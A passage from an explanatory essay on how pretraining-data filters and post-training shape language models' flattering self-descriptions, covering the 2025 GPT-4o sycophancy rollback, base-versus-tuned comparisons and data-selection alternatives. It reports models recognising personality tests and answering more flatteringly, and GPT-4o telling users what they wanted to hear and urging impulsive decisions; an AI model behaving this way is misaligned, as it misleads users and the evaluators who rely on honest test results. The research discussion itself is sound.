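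Post-training could also make the flattering answers true. If a developer trains an assistant to be patient and polite, the assistant is correct when it rates itself that way. Questionnaires alone can't distinguish accurate answers from biased ones, which is why the studies of choices matter.

The fourth explanation is that the model recognises a test. Salecha and colleagues found that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could tell that five random questions came from a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-3.5 and 55% for PaLM 2. The models that recognised the test best tended to shift most toward flattering answers. Telling GPT-4 that a single question came from a Big Five survey had about the same effect as showing it five questions. Test recognition explains when flattering answers appear better than it explains why the model gives them, because something in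 its training must still have linked tests with good behaviour.

### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, shows how audience approval can shape a model after pretraining. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025, and it made the model markedly more flattering and more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. The updated model endorsed users' doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

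During reinforcement learning, a reward signal scores each answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main signal, which had limited flattery, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its automated tests looked good, and the few users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and it released the update.

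A thumbs-up, like an upvote, records one person's reaction with almost no effort, but the two affect a model differently. A vote threshold changes which human writing the model is trained on, so the model can learn only from manners that some writer already had. A reward signal pushes the model towards whichever of its own answers score highest, so it can produce more flattery than any human example contains.

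OpenAI had also changed how the update used memory and recent data, and it doesn't say how much of the flattery came from the buttons alone. The episode is direct evidence only for sycophancy, because the model was praising its users rather than itself. Okada and colleagues treat sycophancy and socially desirable answering as related, with the first aimed at one user's wishes and the second at society's norms.

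### Comparisons that separate the causes

Three of the explanations predict different results when researchers hold one stage of training constant and change another.

| Main cause | Base model | Two base models, only one with filtered text | One base model, two kinds of post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval filters | Already flattering | Differ | Similar |
| Human text in general | Already flattering | Similar | Similar |
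| Post-training | Mostly neutral | Similar | Differ |

Recognition of a test could operate alongside any of them, so checking it requires hiding the purpose of the questions.

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) used factorial surveys to compare base and post-trained versions of language models. In one of its four surveys, people and models acted as landlords and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to invite an applicant to view a home. People rated transgender women 0.21 points lower than men who were not transgender, and transgender men 0.20 points lower. The table gives the corresponding differences for the five models that had both versions.

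| Model | Transgender women, base | Transgender women, post-trained | Transgender men, base | Transgender men, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.17 | +0.15 | +0.09 | +0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | +0.08 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.18 | +0.05 | −0.21 | +0.05 |
| Qwen 3 8B | +0.06 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3 14B | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.00 |

The largest Llama base model answered almost exactly as people did, and its post-trained version reversed the preference, as the post-training explanation predicts. Meta had tried several quality classifiers on Llama 3's pretraining text, but this evidently hadn't led the base model to give the approved answer. The results for the other four models are much less clear. Post-training raised the ratings in six of the ten comparisons in the table, and only the two for Llama 70B showed a large change.

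Across the four surveys, Weeber and colleagues found that post-trained models often favoured groups that people rated lower. The same models still leaned towards stereotypes on a separate test whose questions can't be answered from the facts given. Weeber and colleagues suspect that words such as "trans" trigger a way of responding that the models learned in post-training, but they stress that they haven't proved it. The base models gave many invalid answers, so the results for them rest on much less data.

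Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model families, ranging from base models to final releases. Every base model already deferred to claims in its prompt, and ranked sources in the same order as its post-trained descendants did. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every post-trained model. Models thus seem to learn to defer to claims from pretraining text, and to give way to users' objections during later training. However, some of the difference may arise because base models have little practice as participants in a conversation.

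The cleanest published comparison of post-training methods comes from Reblitz-Richardson. Meta's assistant and the Allen Institute's Tulu 3 both start from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, so they share their pretraining text and any filters applied to it. Under pressure, Meta's version acted against its own judgment, while Tulu 3 showed no detectable gap between judgment and action. Post-training therefore determined whether the gap appeared. This is one preprint by a single author, and it concerns conduct under pressure rather than self-description. The best evidence on personality scores comes from Tice and colleagues, whose post-training removed most of the differences that pretraining text had caused.

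Early learning may still affect a model's later behavior. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites research that tracked patterns of internal activity linked to character traits, including sycophancy, through the pretraining of Olmo 3 and another open model. Patterns from early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistants. The paper itself compares 741 saved versions of models, 504 of them from pretraining, to see when models develop a tendency to yield to pressure. Researchers could track flattering self-description the same way.

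It is hard to compare the two versions of a model fairly. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), another study of sycophancy across training stages, only 15–48% of the base models' responses were usable, compared with more than 90% for most later versions. Researchers can avoid written answers by measuring the probability a model gives to each option, which lets them use the same plain prompt for both versions. But Reblitz-Richardson found that testing an assistant outside its usual chat format can distort the result. For both of the Allen Institute's assistants, doing so reversed the direction of the gap between judgment and action in scenarios with nothing at stake.

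Base models would present themselves favorably whether the cause was audience-approval filtering or human text in general, so comparing them with their post-trained versions can't separate these explanations, however many models are included. Separating them would require matched models trained with and without a filter, and that experiment has not been done for social desirability or for values in general.

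## Other ways to select training text

Developers currently have to choose training text without knowing how an approval filter affects a model's values. They have several alternatives, but each has to compete with approval filtering, which works quite well.

### The case for approval filters

Approval filters need little enough computation to run on a whole crawl, and they remove spam. They can also be easy to inspect. Anyone can understand and dispute a threshold such as "a score of at least 3", and a developer can print the weight a classifier gives each word. Outsiders can inspect a classifier only if its developer publishes it, however, and OpenAI never published the one it used for GPT-3.

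Quality classifiers also save computing. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared selection methods by training more than 500 models. To perform as well as models trained on text chosen by the best method, models needed 1.8 times as much computing with text chosen by DCLM's classifier, and 4.7 times as much with text filtered only by basic rules. DCLM's classifier therefore cut the computing needed by about 60% compared with basic rules alone.

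A more general defence of using votes is that every selection rule reflects somebody's judgement. A 500-character minimum excludes short jokes, and a developer who uses Common Crawl unfiltered accepts its ranking of sites by their links. Votes at least add opinions from outside the company, even if the voters are a narrow group. This seems right, but different rules favour different writing, so a developer can still ask which one changes the voice of a corpus least.

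### Filtering less

The simplest alternative is to drop fewer pages. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, changing one thing about the training text at a time. In one set of experiments they filtered C4 with the classifier used for Google's PaLM model, which took Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites as its examples of good text. They then fine-tuned each model to answer questions and compared it with a model trained on all of C4.

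| Share of C4 kept | Average change, all questions | Change, questions about books |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | +2.5% | −2.2% |
| 84% | +1.0% | −4.0% |
| 73% | +1.2% | −3.5% |
| 46% | +0.7% | −6.7% |

Longpre and colleagues found that removing the lowest-scoring 9% of pages helped most, and that stricter filtering lost much of the gain. The classifier gave academic and biomedical writing low scores, yet performance on questions about those subjects improved the most. Filtering also made the models more likely to produce toxic text, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training on text resembling approved writing makes models better behaved. The researchers could not fully explain this, because removing the highest-scoring pages also made toxic text more likely.

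In the same year, *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* challenged the belief that a good corpus needs hand-picked sources such as books. Its models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained on web text filtered only by rules and deduplication, matched models trained on curated collections. The developers still included some curated text in the final Falcon mixture, which was 84% web text and 16% curated sources, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023).

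Mohri and Duchi asked how good a model can get from a body of text with unlimited computing power. They drew 670 million tokens at random from a pool of 240 trillion, DCLM's copy of all Common Crawl text before 2023, and made five filtered versions. A rule that checks for common English words kept 50% of the sample, a rule against repetition 45%, and an English-language filter 28%. The full set of RefinedWeb rules kept 13%, and DCLM's whole procedure, including its classifier, kept 2%. They trained models of several sizes repeatedly on each version and measured how well each model predicted text from three cleaner collections.

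The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little computing but the best with a lot, though only for models of at least 330 million parameters. A model of 15 million parameters never did better on raw text than on the four more loosely filtered versions, however long it trained. Larger models also benefited from extra pages whose words Mohri and Duchi had shuffled. Their explanation is that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris". They suspect that a large model can keep bad text separate from good, while a small one lacks the capacity.

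The larger the sample, the more passes a model needed before raw text overtook the RefinedWeb version. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over the 670 million tokens, three over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. Extrapolating to the whole pool, Mohri and Duchi estimate that filtering would stop helping at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest recent training runs and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. They count six operations per parameter per token. At 600 tokens per parameter, the ratio in one of their two projections, the model would have about 17 trillion parameters and go over the pool about 40 times.

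The projection also covers only RefinedWeb's rules. Mohri and Duchi did not estimate when raw text would overtake text selected by a classifier like DCLM's on the full pool, the comparison most relevant to audience approval.

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that strict filtering still gives better results on realistic computing budgets. DCLM's classifier selects the top tenth of pages in DCLM's version of RefinedWeb. In models of up to 12.6 billion parameters, ten passes over that tenth gave better test scores than one pass over all the pages. This worked only after the researchers strengthened weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small and discourages memorising. They acknowledge that looser filtering would probably work better if data were much scarcer than computing power, and that their tests may miss knowledge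 that filtering removes.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, since one fixes the number of training tokens and the other lets it grow without limit. The 2025 study that compared 500 models found a trend between their results. The best percentage of its pool to keep rose from 3% at 10^20 operations to 30% at 10^23, roughly following 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25, where C is the number of operations. Extrapolated, the formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10^25 operations, about 25,000 times fewer than in the other estimate. The formula was fitted to a pool that had already been lightly filtered, and it assumes an endless supply of fresh text. Neither extrapolation is very reliable, but both suggest looser filters for larger models.

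Dropping the classifier would remove the penalty that GPT-3's filter put on "I" and "you". The crawler would still favor well-linked sites, and writers would still be hoping to please their readers. The training data would also include far more sales copy from shops and estate agents. If models learn self-presentation from pretraining text, this could make a base model more boastful than one trained on filtered text.

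### Keeping the text and labelling it

A developer can also keep the disapproved text but mark it, so that the model learns from it without treating it as something to imitate. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, using models of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, trained on 3.32 billion tokens. For one test, software rated every sentence of the training text for toxicity. The researchers put a "good" marker before each sentence that scored below a toxicity threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest, then trained the model in the usual way. To generate text, they prompted the finished model with the "good" marker.

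Korbak and colleagues trained a language model on text with markers labelling its toxicity. The model's output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, on a scale where 1 is certain to be toxic, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without markers. They also tried filtering, which meant dropping the worst documents and repeating the others to make up the number of tokens. On toxicity, labelling did better than filtering and stayed closer to GPT-3's predictions, which they used as a rough gauge of general ability. Filtering did better only at reducing Python code that breaks the language's style guide. They also report that labelling during pretraining worked better than training the model normally and correcting it afterwards. Their models were tiny by current standards, and toxicity is easier for software to recognise than boasting.

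Votes could supply the markers instead. Suppose 20% of the posts on a forum pass a vote threshold, and 30% of those are boastful, compared with 10% of the rest. A corpus of only the passing posts would be 30% boastful. A model trained on all the posts with markers should, if it learns perfectly, boast in 30% of its posts after the "approved" marker and in 10% after the other one. Without a marker, it should match the whole forum, at 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%. A developer who always starts with "approved" would therefore get the same rate of boasting as with filtering, but from a model trained on five times as many posts, and could also choose the other marker or none.

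Labels would also let researchers measure how approval affects a model with less computation. They could ask one model to describe itself under each label and compare the answers, without training a second model. No published study seems to have done this with votes. Developers would have to keep the scores, which EleutherAI left out when it added Stack Exchange answers to The Pile.

Recent work on labels has been about speeding up training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts each page's web address before its text for the first 90% of training, then uses plain text for the last 10% so that the model learns to work without the address. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them. Labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference.

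Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, traced this to labels that were too coarse. They used FineWeb-Edu, whose rounded quality scores take only three values. When they gave the score to one decimal place, the label sped up training as much as the address did. The final gain was modest, with an average test score of 47.3% against 46.7% for ordinary training. FineWeb-Edu also excludes every page with a rounded score below 3, so these experiments distinguished good pages from slightly better ones and didn't test what happens when a developer keeps the text that a filter would have dropped.

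Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages and found that labels made them worse at some tasks, because the models became less able to infer from a short passage what kind of text they were reading. An assistant has to make the same inference from a one-line request.

### Balancing kinds of writing before ranking

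With a single cutoff for the whole crawl, the kinds of writing that a classifier scores highly displace the others. A developer can avoid this by sorting pages into groups and keeping the same top-scoring share of each group. One ready-made scheme, which Fan and colleagues used for labels, combines 24 topics with 24 formats to give 576 groups.

Suppose a filter keeps the 1,000 highest-scoring of 10,000 pages, which include 1,000 news reports and 500 personal stories. If a single cutoff keeps 32% of the news reports, as the Reddit-link classifier did in *AboutMe*, and 4% of the personal stories, the corpus has 320 news reports and 20 personal stories. Keeping a tenth of each group instead would still give 1,000 pages, with 100 news reports and 50 personal stories.

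The effect of balancing depends on the classifier, however. The same Reddit-link classifier nearly doubled the share of what appear to be personal blogs, so balancing would reduce it. Balancing also leaves the choice within each group to the classifier. If it keeps the 50 stories most like the pages Reddit users link to, it may still drop the story of the runner who admits to skipping half his training in favor of a tidier one. A developer who cared about voice could drop only the obvious junk from each group and pick at random from the rest.

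This would mean accepting some pages with low scores. The closest evidence on how that affects a model comes from Longpre and colleagues, who removed one kind of source at a time from The Pile. Removing the small social section, about 1% of the text, lowered models' results by 3.7% on questions about web pages and by 3.5% on common-sense questions, though it raised the average over all questions by 0.4%. The best models used all or nearly all of the sources, which suggests that a variety of sources is worth keeping even when some look unpromising.

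Somebody still has to choose the groups and their sizes. Keeping the crawl's own proportions would leave too much text from online shops. Quotas by region or dialect would need software to recognise them, and Deas and colleagues checked such software and found that it often mislabels text.

### Selecting for named tasks

The 2025 study that compared 500 models tested a method called benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR, which selects pages that resemble test questions rather than approved pages. The researchers took over 14,000 examples from ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 10 million web pages. Software converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that similar texts had similar lists. The researchers ranked all the pages by their similarity to each test example, and scored each page by its best rank. They then trained a word-counting classifier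 to recognise the top tenth, and used it on the whole pool.

BETR gave the best results on the ten tests it targeted, but on 39 other tests its largest models averaged 44.2%, against 46.3% for models trained on DCLM's selection. Targeting those 39 tests instead raised that average to 46.4% and still slightly beat DCLM on the original ten. The team did not check whether any of these gains remain after post-training.

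A smaller experiment applied the same method to collections that developers often treat as high-quality text and measured the average score on the ten tests.

| Text that the selected pages had to resemble | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 56.0% |
| GitHub | 52.3% |
| Wikipedia | 55.9% |
| Stack Exchange | 56.3% |
| r/ExplainLikeImFive posts and AI-written answers | 60.2% |
| DM Mathematics, a set of mathematics problems | 60.4% |
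| The 39 other tests | 60.9% |

Selecting text that resembled Wikipedia or Stack Exchange barely helped on these tests. Selecting text that resembled mathematics problems worked well, as did selecting text that resembled DCLM's mixture of Reddit posts and AI-written answers. DCLM's developers chose that mixture by comparing the test scores of different sets of examples, some of them picked by Reddit voters.

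Task-matched selection lets the people who write tests decide which text to keep. They are mostly researchers, who favour questions with answers that a computer can mark. The BETR paper argues that tests record human judgements about which tasks are useful, so a wide range of them should pick out broadly valuable text. That is plausible for knowledge, but few tests reward a writer for being modest, funny or honest about a failure, so this would probably give a dry, impersonal corpus. It would weaken the audience's influence on voice but do little to increase the share of ordinary personal writing.

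A language model can also rate pages in place of an audience. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) describes software that groups similar pages into clusters and has a model rate a sample from each. The software keeps the whole cluster if nearly all the sampled pages are good and discards it if nearly all are bad. It splits mixed clusters and tries again. Models of up to 4 billion parameters did better on eight common tests when trained on these pages than on a random selection. The rating instructions came from FineWeb-Edu, so the standard is its developers' idea of educational text. The software can discard a good page without rating it if the rest of its cluster is bad, which could exclude good pages on subjects such as quilting.

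### Publishing what a filter removes

An audit costs nothing in capability, and it can accompany any of these methods. Longpre and colleagues offer a starting point. Before training their models, they compared kept and dropped text by length, readability, toxicity, sentiment and the amount of personal information. They found, for instance, that the most toxic pages had higher quality scores than the least toxic ones, partly because books score well and contain a lot of swearing. Developers rarely explain why they chose a filter or what it changed. An audit that could test the claims about self-presentation would need to report:

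- how many pages each step removes, and in what order the steps run;
- the share kept for each subject, type of writer, region and dialect, with a check by hand of the software that assigns pages to these groups;
- the share kept for features of voice, such as first-person words, hedging, boasting and politeness, among pages of similar subject and length;
- the scores of the same pages after rewriting in a warmer, more modest or more boastful voice;
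- a random selection of dropped pages, for people to read.

Samples of 10,000 dropped pages and 10,000 kept pages would usually be enough to detect even a small difference, such as 10% of dropped pages and 11% of kept ones being boastful. A single sample of 10,000 pages from the unsorted crawl would work badly, because a filter as strict as GPT-3's would have kept only about 130 of them.

A company may be unable to republish other people's pages, but it could release the address and score of every page it considered, including those it dropped. For OpenWebText2, EleutherAI released the text as well. Web pages change and disappear, so outsiders with only the addresses would need to collect the text soon after release.
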